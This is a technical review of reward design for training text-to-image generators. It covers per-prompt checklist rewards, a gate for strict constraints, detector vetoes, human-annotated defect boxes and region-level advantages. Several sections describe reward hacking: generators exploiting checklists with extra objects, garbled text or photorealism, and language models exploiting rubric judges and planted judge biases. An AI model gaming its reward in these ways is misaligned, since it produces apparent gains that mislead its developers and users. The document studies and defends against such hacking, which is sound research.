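The Arena team first adds a checklist reward. A judge model answers yes/no questions about an image, and the reward is the share it answers favourably. Some checklist rewards, such as VisionReward, use the same questions for every image. Here a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, writes new questions for each prompt before training. It wrote 182,230 questions for the 10,000 prompts, with a median of 17 per prompt and a maximum of 70. During training, the judge, Qwen3.6-27B, looks at each image and answers the questions for its prompt.

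The method comes from *Arena-T2I Hard*, whose instructions to the question writer include an example. For "a red cat sitting on a blue chair", the questions are:

1. Is there a cat?
2. Is the cat red? (depends on 1)
3. Is there a chair?
4. Is the chair blue? (depends on 3)
5. Is the cat sitting on the chair? (depends on 1 and 3)

Suppose the image shows a blue chair with a red cushion and no cat. The answer to question 1 is no, so questions 2 and 5 count as no and are not sent to the judge. The reward is 2/5, or 0.4. Without this rule, the judge might answer yes to question 2 because of the red cushion, which would raise the reward to 0.6. Ban and colleagues tested the rule on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A generator trained without the rule won 45.8% of comparisons with one trained with it. Replacing the tailored questions with 15 generic ones lowered the win rate by 3.4 percentage points.

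For *Arena-T2I Hard*, a human annotator answered 1,810 such questions about 100 images. Qwen3.5-27B, the predecessor of the Arena team's judge, agreed with the annotator 91.9% of the time. That figure understates how much its errors matter for training, because it wrongly answered yes to between 15% and 19% of the questions whose correct answer was no. When a prompt asked for an image of the god Vishnu with eight arms, Qwen3.5-27B counted exactly eight in the result and Gemini 3 Flash did not, so at least one miscounted.

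The questions may only cover what the prompt states or implies. If the prompt asks for a woman in a red coat, a blue coat lowers the reward, but a sixth finger doesn't. The checklist therefore catches prompt mismatches but misses most artifacts, unlike the single question about image flaws used in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. *Arena-T2I Hard* also tried replacing PickScore in the reward with extra questions about how well each object is drawn, such as whether a cat has proper anatomy. The resulting generator did 1.7 points worse overall, and the reward took about ten times as much computation. Because this comparison doesn't isolate the anatomy questions, it is only weak evidence against them.

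### Penalising what nobody requested

Training on a checklist of requested things encourages a generator to add more things. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a forgotten cup of tea. After training on votes and the faithfulness checklist together, the generator also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table. The horse makes it easier for a judge to recognise a toy but spoils the picture.

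Language models exploit checklists in a similar way. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model whose gains came mostly on items that check whether an answer includes something. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), a judge with the checklist preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Items that check for inclusion carried 90.2% of the checklist's weight, and the trained model satisfied more of them by writing longer answers with many claims. A stronger judge doesn't solve this, because the checklist has no items for what got worse.

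The Arena team's second checklist covers the opposite fault. Its 26,213 questions ask whether the image stays within limits on the background, style and additional objects, and a yes always means it does. For a logo with "no background", one question asks whether the background is plain, white or transparent. Another asks whether the image is free of prominent objects, scenery or decoration that the prompt didn't request.

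These questions make images worse if they are applied to every prompt. Someone who types "cat in red moccasins" leaves the setting open, but a generator penalized for every extra object will leave the background blank. In one of the team's examples, the background turned flat white. So a language model first sorts the prompts into strict, neutral and open ones, and the constraint reward applies only to the strict ones. The model classed 3,140 of the 10,000 prompts as strict, including "top down pixel trader space ship with no background".

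Two of the paper's authors checked this gate by labelling 400 prompts as strict or not strict. Their labels matched the language model's 89.5% of the time. They judged 20 of the 120 prompts that the model labelled strict to be not strict, so users might have welcomed some invention on about one in six of the prompts with an active constraint reward.

### Putting the rewards on one scale

The preference score is an unbounded number, while the two checklist rewards are shares between 0 and 1. If the team simply added them, the reward with the largest spread would dominate. They therefore normalise each reward separately, an idea from *GDPO* (2026):

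z = (r − μ) / (σ + ε).

r is an image's raw score on one reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward over the current batch, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose, for illustration, that preference scores have a standard deviation of 2 and faithfulness scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. Relative to an average image, an image one standard deviation higher on preference and one lower on faithfulness gains 2 and loses 0.1 in a raw sum, but gains 1 and loses 1 after normalisation.

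The total reward is then

R = z(preference) + z(faithfulness) + g × z(constraints),

where g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for all others. The three parts have equal weight, and the team didn't tune the weights. To get an advantage, they subtract the mean of R over the 24 images made from the same prompt and divide by the standard deviation over the batch, which holds 1,152 images from 48 prompts. The training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, turns this advantage into a weight between 0 and 1. It moves the generator toward images with weights above one half and away from images with lower ones.

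Dividing by the batch's standard deviation also reduces the effect of tiny gaps. If the standard deviation of HPS over a whole batch were 0.03, the advantages for the shoes and the chair would shrink from −1 and +1 to −0.115 and +0.115. The flawed image would still have the higher advantage, but it would influence the generator much less.

### A detector that can only cancel reward

Training on all three rewards produced what the paper calls the Stage 1 model. The Arena team then reviewed 205 failures of the best Stage 1 model and found two recurring exploits. Some images had garbled lettering, for example on a napkin, where the prompt had asked for no text. Others were photorealistic although the prompt had asked for another style, such as a cartoon or a storybook illustration in the style of Elsa Beskow. The untrained generator had kept the storybook style.

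The team wrote a detector for each exploit, again with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. The text detector checks every image for garbled, misspelled or pointlessly repeated text. Photorealism is harder to judge from one image, so the other detector compares the new image with the untrained generator's image for the same prompt to determine which looks more photographic. It makes this comparison in both orders, and only when the prompt calls for a non-photographic style.

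A detector's verdict changes only the preference part of the reward:

z′ = z − v × max(z, 0).

The value of v is 1 if any applicable detector finds its exploit, and 0 otherwise. For example, two images might have normalised preference scores of +1.2 and −0.4.

| Image | Preference score | No exploit found (v = 0) | Exploit found (v = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.2 | +1.2 | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 |
| B | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 − 0 = −0.4 |

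If image A has garbled text and image B is clean, the veto cuts A's lead from 1.6 to 0.4. B is still behind, so the checklists would have to make up the remaining difference. In a group of 24, image A falls below the group's average preference score if the other images average more than 0. If B is the image with garbled text, the veto has no effect.

The alternative is to reward each pass separately, but the generator could then earn reward even if the picture got worse. It could pass the text detector by leaving out all lettering, including lettering that the prompt requested, or pass the style detector by making every picture flatter than the untrained generator would. With a veto, a clean image gets the same preference score it would have had anyway, so passing adds no reward. A generator might still learn to produce garbled text that the judge overlooks, but it would only recover the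 preference reward that the veto would have taken away.

In the team's test, the veto did much better than adding detector verdicts as a reward. With the Arena reward, the win rate was 0.635 with the veto and 0.526 with the added reward. With PickScore, it was 0.571 and 0.419. The scale of the added reward may explain part of this difference. If 5% of images fail a detector and the trainer normalises the verdicts like the other rewards, a pass is worth about +0.23 and a failure about −4.4, which would outweigh all the other rewards in the sum.

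The veto also has a weakness. It acts only on scores above the batch average, and the batch mixes 48 prompts whose Bradley-Terry scores aren't directly comparable. If all of a prompt's images score low, even the best one may fall below that average, and the veto then doesn't penalize garbled text in it.

Both detectors also exist only because the team looked through failures and recognised a pattern. Longer training or another generator could produce exploits that nobody has written a question for.

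### How much each part contributed

The table gives win rates against the untrained FLUX.2-dev. Each row is the best of five checkpoints from one training run, except the last, which combines two runs. The 95% intervals are about ±2.5 points and don't cover the variation between training runs, since the team used a single random seed.

| Reward in training | Arena reward, judged by Gemini | Arena reward, judged by GPT-5.4 | PickScore, judged by Gemini | PickScore, judged by GPT-5.4 |
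|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.417 | 0.461 | 0.517 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.577 | 0.537 |
| Also constraints, on all prompts | 0.605 | 0.556 | 0.520 | 0.499 |
| Also constraints, on strict prompts | 0.642 | 0.561 | 0.581 | 0.611 |
| Also detectors with veto | 0.635 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
| Average of the last two models | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.626 | 0.623 |

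The faithfulness checklist accounts for most of the improvement, adding between 2 and 14 points. But it can't replace votes. When the generator was trained on the checklist alone, it won only 37% of comparisons, and its images lost detail and sometimes the requested style.

The case for the constraint checklist is weaker. With Gemini as the judge, the Arena paper reports that the checklist adds 7.1 points with the paper's own reward and 4.9 with PickScore, but the win rates in its table give 5.3 and 0.4. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the gains are 0.4 and 7.4. On 791 prompts from an outside benchmark, the win rate rose from 0.556 to 0.563 with the checklist. The gate has better support, because in all four columns limiting the constraints to strict prompts did better than applying them to every prompt.

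Adding the detectors didn't raise the overall win rate, but it changed the reasons for the wins. Clean text accounted for 9% of them, up from 3%, and faithfulness for 16%, up from 9%. The model trained with detectors lost clearly to the untrained generator on 234 prompts, and the model trained without them lost clearly on 204, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. Because the failures differed, the team averaged the changes that the two runs had made to the generator's weights, which gave the best result in every column. Averaging two checkpoints from a single run helped less.

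To measure what the five million votes contributed, the team repeated the Stage 1 training with versions of the reward model trained on fewer votes. The win rate was 0.537 with 10,000 votes, 0.607 with 100,000, 0.611 with 500,000 and 0.642 with the full set. So 10,000 votes and two checklists did at least as well as five million votes without checklists. Going from 100,000 votes to the full set, more than fifty times as many, raised the win rate by 3.5 points. PickScore was trained on about 500,000 public votes, and with GPT-5.4 as judge, the final PickScore model had a higher win rate than the final model trained on Arena's reward. The full recipe with PickScore and only 1,000 prompts, which the team is releasing, reached 0.615 with Gemini as judge. A developer without Arena's data could therefore get most of the benefit.

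### One judge behind every reward

Qwen3.6-27B answers the questions in both checklists and runs both detectors, and the Arena reward model is a further-trained copy of it, so the parts of the reward are less independent than they look. If the model's features don't distinguish five fingers from six, none of the parts will penalise a hand with six.

A generator can also learn to exploit its judge's biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge that scored text against checklists, and the models being trained learned to exploit them. Grading the same outputs with a stronger judge from another model family can help detect this. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) treats a growing gap between the two judges' scores as the sign of hacking. The Arena team's models showed clear gains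 when judged by Gemini and GPT-5.4, which come from different families than Qwen, so the gains aren't only from exploiting Qwen's biases. But both judges are also VLMs and may share Qwen's weakness on small details.

### Scores from human voters

The strongest evidence comes from human votes. The Arena team entered its models in the public leaderboard, where voters didn't know which generator had made each image.

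| Generator | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1133 ± 14 | 1202 ± 13 |
| Ideogram 4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1224 ± 13 |

On this scale, a 69-point lead corresponds to winning about 60% of votes, and a 20-point lead to about 53%. FLUX.2-dev had reached 1190 after Stage 1, so most of its gain came before the detectors and weight averaging.

The team trained Ideogram 4 without the detectors because they saw no clear exploits in its Stage 1 images. But training had damaged its lettering, so they added a reward for text that the prompt explicitly requests. A VLM transcribes the image without seeing the prompt, and software compares the transcript with the requested words. Even with this reward, training Ideogram 4 on Arena's preference reward without the checklists cut its win rate to 0.266, compared with 0.507 for FLUX.2-dev. Perhaps a generator that already does well with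 voters has less to gain and more to lose from a reward learned from votes.

In September 2026, the trained Ideogram 4 scored higher than every other open model on the leaderboard. The field has advanced since then. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings, the 11th-place image generator scored 1296 in late November.

Arena has an interest in these results because it trained the models and runs the leaderboard that ranks them, though blind voting limits how far that could distort the scores. A bigger concern is that the training prompts, the votes behind the reward model and the votes in the final test all come from the same website, so the models may have adapted to the tastes of its visitors. *Arena-T2I Hard* offers a small check outside the leaderboard, a separate study in which its simpler recipe of PickScore plus the faithfulness checklist won 55.9%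 of human votes against the untrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

All of these votes are coarse labels, so FLUX.2-dev could have gained its 69 points without drawing hands any better. The Arena team didn't report how often hands or objects were malformed before and after training.

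## Drawing a box around every defect

To measure how often an image generator draws malformed hands, or to train against such flaws directly, a developer can pay people to mark them. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* was an early large-scale attempt. Its 27 annotators spent about 3,000 hours on 18,000 images. Three people marked each image, taking a little over three minutes each, or ten minutes per image in total. The team asked for points because people can place them much faster than they can draw boxes. It then turned each person's points into a heatmap and averaged the three, so a flaw that all three people had marked stood out more than one that only one person had marked.

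The annotators' ratings also provided evidence that a reward learned from votes can be insensitive to artifacts. PickScore correlated at 0.35 with their ratings of how well an image fits its prompt, but at only 0.01 with their plausibility ratings. PickScore's values aren't strictly comparable between prompts, which probably weakens both correlations but doesn't explain the gap between them. A model trained on the plausibility ratings reached a correlation of 0.69.

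The team used this model to improve a generator called Muse. They made eight images for each of 12,564 prompts, kept the best one if its predicted plausibility was high enough, and trained Muse further on the kept images. In comparisons on 100 other prompts, six people preferred the new version 52% of the time and the old one 17% of the time. But this experiment used only the plausibility score. The team used the heatmaps only to choose which regions of finished images to repaint.

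### Putting the marks into training

In *Focus-N-Fix* (2025), Xing, Saha and colleagues used the predicted heatmaps during training. For each prompt, they generate one image with the original generator and another with the generator in training, both from the same random noise. A model trained on the Rich Human Feedback data marks the flawed region in the original's image. Training then maximises

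reward(new image) − λ × ‖(1 − M) ⊙ (original image − new image)‖.

M is 1 inside the flawed region and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The last term therefore measures how much the picture has changed outside the region, and λ sets how heavily those changes are penalized. The reward is still a single score for the whole image, and the map only restricts where the generator can change the picture to raise that score.

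The team tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 100 prompts for which it had drawn obvious artifacts. Eleven people per prompt rated the new image as better than the original (+1), comparable (0) or worse (−1). The average rating for artifacts was 0.294 with the restriction and 0.207 without it. For fit to the prompt, the averages were 0.100 and 0.012. Without the restriction, the generator sometimes avoided a flaw by drawing a different picture. When asked for a power drill, for example, it changed the drill's shape and added hands. Xing and colleagues note that the method can't improve style, which has no location, and that a missing object is hard to place on a map. They also computed some maps from ordinary scalar classifiers instead of human marks.

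In *ImageDoctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM on the Rich Human Feedback data to predict both the scores and the heatmaps. Because a VLM produces text, they added a small decoder network that turns its image features into a heatmap. The VLM lists boxes that may contain flaws, reasons about them in words, and then gives its scores. Its scores for fit to the prompt correlated with human ratings at 0.81, up from 0.47 for the original Rich Human Feedback model. The heatmaps hardly improved. Their correlation with the annotators' maps rose from 0.556 to 0.571 for artifacts and from 0.212 to 0.225 for prompt mismatches. Guo and colleagues say the mismatch maps are weak because annotators may disagree about which region is at fault.

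Guo and colleagues also used ImageDoctor as a reward for training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They claim a 10% improvement over scalar rewards, which matches the rise in ImageReward score from 1.002 after training on PickScore to 1.100 after training on ImageDoctor's scores and heatmaps. Training on ImageDoctor's scores alone gave 1.029, so adding the heatmaps raised the score by about 7%. But ImageReward can miss the same flaws as voters, so even this gain is weak evidence of better local detail.

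### 30,096 images with boxes

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Where, What, Why, and Importance*, built a larger dataset, SDG-30K (short for structured defect grounding), using images from four newer generators, including FLUX.2-dev. Its 112 annotators spent about 1,085 hours on 30,096 images, or about 2.2 minutes per image.

An annotator drew a tight box around each defect, labelled it as an artifact or a prompt mismatch, and wrote a short reason in Chinese, such as "left hand has six fingers". The annotator then checked the whole image again for missed defects, and two rounds of review followed. Nobody saw boxes suggested by a machine. About 25% of the images had no defects, 36% had only artifacts, 16% had only mismatches and 23% had both.

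Assuming a vote takes ten seconds, annotators could cast about 390,000 votes in the same 1,085 hours. For a developer who already has 100,000 votes, drawing boxes may well be a better use of that time, since the Arena team gained little from adding millions more votes.

People supplied only the box, the type of defect and the short reason. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the other fields:

- a longer English description of each defect
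- a chain of reasoning that leads to the defects
- an importance score from 1 to 100 for each defect

Gemini's prompt included the human-drawn boxes and an instruction to write as if it had found the defects independently. Its reasoning therefore explains defects that were already marked and doesn't show how anyone found them.

The importance scores later act as weights in the reward, so their accuracy matters. To check them, two people each sorted 250 boxes into five tiers of severity without seeing Gemini's scores. They chose Gemini's tier 64.8% of the time, and that tier or a neighbouring one 97.2% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because most scores lie near the middle. Always choosing the middle tier would be at most one tier off, except on the rare critical and negligible defects. The rank correlation of 0.786 is better evidence that Gemini orders defects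 much as people do. Each box had only one human rating, so this check can't measure how well people agree with each other about severity.

Even accurate importance scores can work against fine detail. Gemini's instructions give more weight to defects that are easy to spot, change the meaning of the picture, cover a large area or affect the main subject. In one published example, a detector trained on these scores reported a ballerina's two malformed hands and her pose, which didn't match the prompt. It gave the pose an importance of 95 and each hand 22.

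### How far people agree on a defect

Sixteen people who had not worked on the original labels marked the 1,151 test images again. Zhang and colleagues compared the two sets of boxes using intersection over union, which divides the area two boxes share by the total area they cover. Suppose two people each draw a square 100 pixels wide around the same hand, but one square is 34 pixels to the right of the other. The squares share 6,600 pixels and together cover 13,400, so their intersection over union is 0.49.

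A program then pairs the boxes one to one within each type of defect, and counts the pairs whose overlap reaches a threshold. The box F1 is

F1 = 2 × matched pairs / (boxes in one set + boxes in the other).

If one person draws four boxes, another draws three, and one pair reaches the threshold, the F1 is 2/7, or 0.29. People agreed about this well on artifacts, with an F1 of 0.278 at a threshold of 0.5. They agreed better on mismatches, with an F1 of 0.409 at the same threshold.

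Some of this disagreement is about where a defect ends, since one person may box the fingers and another the whole hand. Most such differences don't count as disagreements at a threshold of 0.1, but the F1 still only rises to 0.462 for artifacts and 0.563 for mismatches. People must therefore often disagree about which defects an image contains. The new annotators also marked artifacts in 23% of the images that had none in the original labels.

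Treating the boxes as ground truth is therefore risky. After two rounds of review, most boxes probably mark real flaws, but the absence of a box is weak evidence that a region is sound. When a detector finds a real flaw that the annotators missed, the test counts it as an error. Missing boxes in the training data also train the detector not to report such flaws.

A detector can exceed the human F1, which Zhang and colleagues call an upper bound. If every box marks a real defect and each person independently finds a share q of the defects, two people agree with an F1 of q. A perfect detector compared with one person gets 2q / (1 + q), which is 0.63 when q is 0.462. One version of their detector, trained without the written reasoning, scored 0.288 on artifacts at the stricter threshold, slightly above the human 0.278.

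More annotators per image would reduce the problem, but each one adds to the cost. Using defects inserted by a program avoids it, because their locations are already known.

### Training a detector

The detector is a version of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small VLM. It takes an image and its prompt and writes some reasoning, then a list of defects with their coordinates, types, descriptions and importance scores. It first learned to imitate the reasoning and lists in the dataset. For this stage, the team made three copies of each example and randomly shifted every coordinate by up to 1% of the image's width or height, so that the model would not depend on exact box positions.

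The team then trained the detector with GRPO. It wrote eight answers per image, and each answer earned

0.6 × location + 0.25 × description + 0.15 × importance,

or −1 if the format was invalid. The location part favours false alarms over misses. Reporting nothing earns 0.3 on a clean image and −0.8 on a defective one, while a false alarm on a clean image earns −0.3. If reporting a defect typically earns 0.4 on a defective image (an assumed figure), then reporting one pays whenever the chance of a defect exceeds one in three. This may be why GRPO slightly improved the boxes but led to more false alarms.

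The table compares the detector with two general-purpose VLMs not trained on the task. Clean accuracy is the share of images with no annotated defects of a given type in which the judge also reported none. Box F1 uses the 0.5 threshold.

| Judge | Artifacts: clean accuracy | Artifacts: box F1 | Mismatches: clean accuracy | Mismatches: box F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.118 | 0.035 | 0.513 | 0.292 |
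| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.076 | 0.200 | 0.672 | 0.307 |
| Detector after imitation | 0.697 | 0.255 | 0.799 | 0.376 |
| Detector after GRPO | 0.560 | 0.263 | 0.732 | 0.387 |
| New human annotators | 0.774 | 0.278 | 0.818 | 0.409 |

GPT-5.4 reported artifacts in 88% of the images that had none, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 92%. This failure is hard to see in their F1 scores on the simpler task of deciding whether an image has any artifacts, which were 0.736 and 0.733, not far below the human score of 0.792. About 59% of the images in the dataset have artifacts, so a program that always reported an artifact would get an F1 score of about 0.74.

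Some of the false alarms may be real flaws that the original annotators missed, but most can't be, since the new annotators marked artifacts in only 23% of these images. Asking for a list of defects may also encourage a model to find some, so better wording might help, and newer models may do better. A VLM that reports too many artifacts could still be usable as a reward in GRPO, where a false alarm raised for every image in a group cancels out. GPT-5.4's low box F1 is a more serious problem, because it means the model rarely located artifacts correctly.

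Zhang and colleagues also tested their detector on the Rich Human Feedback images, without training on them. ImageDoctor had a higher F1 for detecting whether an image had artifacts (0.952 against 0.812), while their detector did better on mismatches (0.655 against 0.250). They take the mismatch result as evidence that their approach generalises. However, about 93% of the test images have marked artifacts and 86% have marked mismatches, so a detector that always answered yes would score about 0.96 on artifacts and 0.92 on mismatches, better than either model.

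### A separate reward for each location

Zhang and colleagues then used the detector to train the generator FLUX.1-dev, with a method they call BoxFlow-GRPO. It starts from an ordinary score for the whole image, in this case from UnifiedReward, and subtracts a penalty wherever the detector has drawn a box. The generator works on a grid that is coarser than the pixels of the final picture. At row h and column w of that grid, the reward is

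R(h, w) = R − 0.5 σ W_art(h, w) − 0.05 σ W_mis(h, w).

R is the image's overall score, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores in its group. W_art is the highest importance among the artifact boxes that cover the location, divided by 100, or 0 if no artifact box covers it. W_mis is defined the same way for mismatch boxes. Mismatch boxes cover 9.9 times as much area as artifact boxes on average, so mismatches have a smaller coefficient to keep them from dominating the total penalty.

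The advantage is also computed location by location, across the eight images in a group. For image k it is

A_k(h, w) = (R_k(h, w) − mean at (h, w)) / standard deviation at (h, w).

For a small example with invented numbers, take four images of the woman with the tennis racket, with scores of 1.0, 2.4, 2.6 and 4.0. Their mean is 2.5 and σ is 1.063. In the image that scored 2.6, the detector has boxed a fused hand in the lower left quarter (importance 60) and a blue coat across the lower half (importance 80). The other three images have no boxes. The two penalties are

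hand: 0.5 × 1.063 × 0.60 = 0.319

coat: 0.05 × 1.063 × 0.80 = 0.043.

On a grid of two rows and two columns, the rewards and advantages for this image are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half | reward 2.600, advantage +0.09 | reward 2.600, advantage +0.09 |
| Lower half | reward 2.239, advantage −0.16 (hand and coat) | reward 2.557, advantage +0.06 (coat) |

Training makes the lower left quarter less likely and the rest of the picture slightly more likely, including the other half of the blue coat. The advantage changed sign at the hand only because the image scored close to the group's average. If the only box had been around the same hand in the image that scored 4.0, the advantage there would have fallen from 1.41 to 1.32, and training would still have reinforced the fused hand. An artifact can lower the advantage by at most half a standard deviation, and one with an importance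 of 22, like the ballerina's hands, lowers it by 0.11.

The location-by-location comparison also adds noise. Images made from the same prompt can have different layouts, so a hand in one image may be compared with a patch of wall in another.

ImageDoctor's heatmap has a weaker effect in practice. The paper by Guo and colleagues defines an advantage for each pixel in much the same way. But according to Zhang and colleagues, the public training code gives the whole image a single advantage A and multiplies the loss at each location by 1 − H, where H is the heatmap's value between 0 and 1. The effective advantage is then A × (1 − H). For the image that scored 2.6, a heatmap value of 0.6 at the hand would reduce the advantage from +0.09 to +0.04.

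Such a mask can weaken the push toward a flawed hand but can't reverse it. It can even remove the penalty on a flaw. If the image that scored 1.0 had a fused hand with a heatmap value of 1, its advantage would be zero at the hand and −1.41 elsewhere, so training would discourage everything in the picture except the fused hand.

### Mostly learned measures

BoxFlow-GRPO raised all five of the team's measures after 500 training steps on FLUX.1-dev, by 2.4% on average. The largest gain was 8.1% in realism, measured as the probability that a picture is real according to Forensic-Chat, a fake-image detector. Ordinary Flow-GRPO, with the same UnifiedReward score but no boxes, lowered realism by 29.4%, and its pictures came to look more like illustration and anime.

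The team repeated the comparison on another generator, Qwen-Image, with 1,200 steps. The table shows changes relative to the untrained generator. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt.

| Measure | Flow-GRPO with UnifiedReward | ImageDoctor with heatmaps | BoxFlow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | +2.6% | +0.5% | +0.6% |
| CLIPScore | −4.7% | −2.9% | −0.4% |
| HPSv3 | +16.1% | +1.6% | +1.4% |
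| DeQA | +3.0% | −9.4% | +1.1% |
| Realism | −23.0% | −15.2% | +3.0% |
| Average | −1.2% | −5.1% | +1.1% |

BoxFlow-GRPO's lead over Flow-GRPO depends entirely on the realism score. Without that score, the average change is +4.3% for Flow-GRPO and +0.7% for BoxFlow-GRPO. All five measures are scores from learned models, and none counts malformed hands or objects. PickScore and HPSv3 are trained on human votes, and the realism score can rise just because a picture looks more like a photograph. Zhang and colleagues don't report a human comparison of the trained generators or a count of defects before and after training.

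It is also unclear how much of the result comes from the boxes. They change the reward by about half a standard deviation at most, and only in the boxed regions, which seems too little to turn a 29.4% loss of realism into an 8.1% gain. Another difference from Flow-GRPO could matter as much. Both methods limit each update according to how much it changes the probability of an output, but BoxFlow-GRPO calculates that change separately for each location. This may simply have made training gentler, which would fit the small changes on most measures. A run with randomly placed boxes would help separate the two explanations, but the team doesn't report one.

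The average gain on FLUX.1-dev was 2.4% with a mismatch coefficient of 0.05, but it fell to 0.7% with a coefficient of 0.25 and to 1.3% with 0.025. The team measured these variants on the same prompts as the main result, so the 2.4% figure may be somewhat optimistic.

Human judgments support a different use of the boxes, which is to guide repairs. Zhang and colleagues gave the detector's boxes and descriptions to the image editor GPT-Image-1.5 and had it repair the pictures. In blind comparisons on 873 images, two annotators preferred these repairs 10.3% of the time, preferred edits made from the caption alone 2.8% of the time, and saw no difference in the rest. By the detector's own count, defects fell by 38% with the boxes and by 31% without them, so the editor could make most of the repairs without boxes.

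### Written characters, where annotators have a reference

Dense labels should be more reliable when annotators can check each detail against a correct version. *GlyphPrinter* (Shuai, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits its labels to written characters for which such a version exists. Rewards for lettering usually come from text-recognition models, which may recognize a Chinese character despite a missing or extra stroke, so a wrong character can earn the full reward. For *GlyphPrinter*, annotators instead compared each generated character with a correctly rendered one and marked it right or wrong. They then checked one another's work until they had resolved all errors. The dataset has 7,117 images.

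The team used the marks in a regional form of DPO. Suppose the text should be "12345", and one image has only 1, 2 and 3 right while another has only 4 and 5 right. Ordinary DPO would prefer the whole first image because it has more correct characters, so training would also favour its malformed 4 and 5 over the correct ones in the second. The regional version applies the DPO loss to parts of the images, so training favours 1, 2 and 3 from the first image and 4 and 5 from the second. It also compares right and wrong characters within the same image.

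On a test of complex Chinese characters, the generator initially rendered 69.8% of the texts correctly, as read by a VLM. Further training on the labelled images without using the marks raised this to 74.1%, and training only on the correct regions raised it to 75.5%. Regional DPO, which also learns from the wrong characters, reached 80.2%. An extra adjustment while generating the text regions raised this to 83.5%.

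Since a VLM can overlook a wrong stroke, the team also asked 20 volunteers to compare the characters with the rendered versions. Their average accuracy rating rose from 7.53 to 8.31 out of 10, while their aesthetics rating barely changed (7.95 before, 7.91 after). Very small characters remain a weakness, which Shuai and colleagues attribute to the network that compresses images for the generator.

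## Spreading one score over the regions of an image

Human-drawn boxes locate the flaws in a picture, but annotating SDG-30K took 1,085 hours. An alternative is to take an ordinary whole-image reward and work out which regions contributed to it. *SGA-Flow-GRPO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with the gradient of a reward model and needs no new labels. The method is now called ReSC-Flow-GRPO.

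Ordinary Flow-GRPO gives every part of an image the same advantage. This does no harm on average, but it adds noise. Suppose the wall behind the woman with the tennis racket has no effect on the reward. Similar walls will appear about equally often in images with positive and negative advantages, so the updates from them cancel out, but only over many groups. Concentrating the advantage on the regions that affected the reward should therefore make training faster. It is less clear whether this can also train the generator to avoid flaws that the whole-image score misses.

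### From one advantage to one per patch

The method first splits the generator's likelihood. At each denoising step, Flow-GRPO draws every number in the next state of the image from a bell curve around the network's prediction. The log-probability of the whole step is the sum over all these numbers, so a program can just as well add them up within each small patch. For patch p, the trainer computes

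r(p) = exp( ℓ_new(p) − ℓ_old(p) ),

where ℓ_new is the patch's log-probability under the current generator and ℓ_old is the same quantity under the version that made the image. Once r(p) has moved more than 0.2 from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, the trainer stops pushing that patch further. BoxFlow-GRPO also calculates this ratio location by location.

The credit for each patch comes from the reward's gradient, which measures how much the reward would change if a pixel changed slightly. Let G be the size of this gradient at a given place. Its scale differs greatly between images, so Yang and colleagues normalise it as

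z = (G − median of G) / MAD,

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the G values from their own median. A sigmoid then turns z into a credit between 0 and 1:

S = 1 / (1 + e^(z/τ)), with τ = 0.1.

Finally, the trainer multiplies the image's advantage by S.

The table gives invented gradient sizes for four patches of the picture of the woman, who has a blue coat instead of the red one the prompt asked for and a fused hand on the racket. The median size is 1.95. The distances from it are 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 and 2.05, so the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 0.5.

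| Patch | G | z | Credit S | If the image's advantage is +1.2 | If it is −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and racket | 1.0 | −1.9 | 1.00 | +1.20 | −1.20 |
| Face | 1.9 | −0.1 | 0.73 | +0.88 | −0.88 |
| Wall | 2.0 | +0.1 | 0.27 | +0.32 | −0.32 |
| Blue coat | 4.0 | +4.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The median makes the result robust to outliers. If the coat's gradient were 40 instead of 4, no credit in the table would change. Rescaling between the smallest and largest values would instead put the other three patches in the bottom 3% of the range.

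At τ = 0.1, the map is close to a binary mask, although Yang and colleagues present it as a smooth alternative to cutting out objects with a segmentation model. By definition, at least half the pixels lie one MAD or more from the median, and each of those gets a credit below 0.0001 or above 0.9999. Reducing the pixel map to one value per patch may make the credits less extreme. The team tried only τ = 0.1 and three smaller values, which make the map sharper, and 0.1 did best. A larger τ would make the map smoother and might work better.

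### Less credit where the gradient is large

Yang and colleagues give more credit to regions where the reward's gradient is small. They reason that the gradient shows how the image would have to change to score higher, so a region that already fits the prompt has little to gain, and its gradient is small. Although regions with large gradients have more influence on the reward, the largest gradients in their example images often lay on regions that had little to do with the prompt.

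Giving a region more credit when its gradient is smaller is plausible if the region affects the reward. Suppose a region contributes −(x − x*)² to the reward, where x is its current state and x* the ideal one. The gradient's size is 2|x − x*|, which falls to zero as the region becomes right. But the gradient is also zero for a region that has no effect on the reward, so a badly drawn hand gets full credit if it doesn't change the score.

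The reasoning also fails for images with a negative advantage, because the method uses the same map for them. In the last column of the table, the blue coat has the largest gradient, so by the team's interpretation it conflicts most with the prompt. But it gets no penalty, while the trainer discourages the parts that match the prompt.

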